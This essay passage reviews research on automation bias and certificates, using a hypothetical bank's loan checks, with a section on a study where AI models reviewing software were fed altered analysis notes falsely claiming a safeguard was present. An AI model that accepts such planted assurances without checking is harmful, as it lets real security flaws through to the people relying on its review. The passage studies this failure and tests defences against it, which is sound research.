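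In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched their answer on whether the figure was above 25 per cent to match the AI's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of about 4 to 9 per cent.

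People seem less likely to challenge an AI system's output when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. At the bank, accepting a certified loan might take one click, while questioning it would mean a fifteen-minute call to an employer.

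Experts doing their own jobs appear less vulnerable to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Loan officers have the relevant expertise, but one with a quota of 400 approvals a day may behave more like an online worker paid by the task.

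### Trust labels and detailed rules

Experiments on AI trust labels have mostly measured whether people trust a labelled system, not whether they notice its mistakes. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). A label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about a model's performance.

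A label could also encourage scrutiny. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied AI-written course materials that named the expert who had checked them. It argues that such a label can be "a prompt to scrutiny rather than a substitute for it". However, the study examined how much students learned, not whether they caught errors the expert had missed.

The bank could also replace its four rules with an open standard, such as "make sure the borrower can afford the loan", since detailed rules might narrow people's attention. In an experiment published in 2018, Constantine Boussalis, Yuval Feldman and Henry Smith asked people to edit a document and gave them either general or detailed instructions. Those with detailed instructions did better work. This result may not apply to the bank, because the instructions explained how to do the task being measured, while a rule about interest rates doesn't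 explain how to judge affordability.

### AI reviewers and false assurances

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) comes closest to testing a certificate on an individual case. Liu and Gao asked AI models to decide whether pieces of software contained a security flaw, and gave some of the models notes from an automated analysis tool. They altered some notes to falsely report that a safeguard was present, and others to falsely report that one was missing.

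False assurances reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the safeguard and often found it. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. A reviewer who behaved this way would investigate a loan that failed its check but accept one that passed.

Unlike these notes, the bank's certificate is accurate. True notes made little difference to the models' accuracy, which suggests that an accurate certificate may do no harm. However, in a pilot with 30 pairs of flawed and corrected programs, Liu and Gao gave a model true facts as a checklist. The model judged only about half as many pairs correctly as it had without the facts, because it called more programs safe after working through the list. Critics of certificates fear this effect, but the evidence comes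 from one model and a very small sample.

People may not react as these models did, but the results would apply more directly if banks used AI models to review loans.

### Thousands of approvals

In the loan example, about one application in 200 leads to an unaffordable loan. A loan officer who spent five minutes on each certified application would see one of these roughly every 17 hours. People often miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

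This problem exists without certificates, but certificates could make it worse by leading the officer to trust a mark that does not predict whether a loan is affordable. Of every 200 loans marked as passed, 199 turn out to be affordable, but the same share of unmarked loans would have been too, because none of the four rules concerns affordability. An officer who sees only certified loans cannot make this comparison, so the mark seems to predict a good loan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a few weeks without a visible mistake could have a lasting effect.

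Airports deal with rare threats by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays their screeners examine. A bank could similarly add test applications with known errors. If one application in 20 were a test, the officer would see an error about every 100 minutes, and the bank would learn how many errors its staff miss. As with a regulator's spot checks, the bank would need to keep varying the errors.

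### Certificates that list what they leave out

Defenders of certificates could reply that a certificate can draw attention to its own gaps. The bank might print "Nobody has confirmed this borrower's income" under the four passed rules, so that a loan officer would know to check the income.

Some evidence from AI systems supports this. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gave AI agents the results of software tools, with or without disclosures that put those results in context. The disclosures greatly reduced claims that the results didn't support, except in cases about where information came from. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an instruction to verify a scientific manuscript raised the share of errors that two AI models caught from 12.1 to 22.2 per cent, though they still missed more than three-quarters of the errors.

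Liu and Gao found that instructions were unreliable. The best one, which told a model to treat assurances as claims it should verify, worked at first but failed on new programs. They got better results by having a model check each note against the program in a separate step, and then showing the reviewer which notes were wrong. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model, although the gain for another was smaller and could have been due to chance. For the bank, this would mean having someone compare the income with a payslip before the officer sees the file, which costs more than printing a warning.

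Warnings can also backfire with people. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adviser recommended the worse of two dice games and would gain if the other person chose it. Without disclosure, 52 per cent of people followed the advice. When the adviser disclosed this conflict of interest, 81 per cent did, even though they trusted the advice less. They felt that refusing would imply the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the warning came from someone else, or when people could decide in private. A loan officer might feel similar pressure if a colleague handed over a certified loan and mentioned that nobody had checked the income, so the warning should probably come from the software.

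A printed warning might also affect the people who issue the certificate. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest felt freer to mislead, and a bank that has said publicly that it doesn't check incomes may likewise feel less obliged to start checking them.

Asking the officer a specific question may work better than a warning. Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. They also cite research in which explanations helped if they made the answer easy to check. The bank could show the officer the payslip, ask whether the borrower can afford $313 a month, and reveal the certificate only after the officer answers.

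A bank could test all this by giving its loan officers an application with two digits of the income swapped. It would randomly assign each officer to see no certificate, an ordinary certificate, a certificate with a printed warning, or a certificate that appears only after the officer has judged affordability. If half the officers with no certificate caught the error and only 40 per cent did in another group, the bank would need about 390 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
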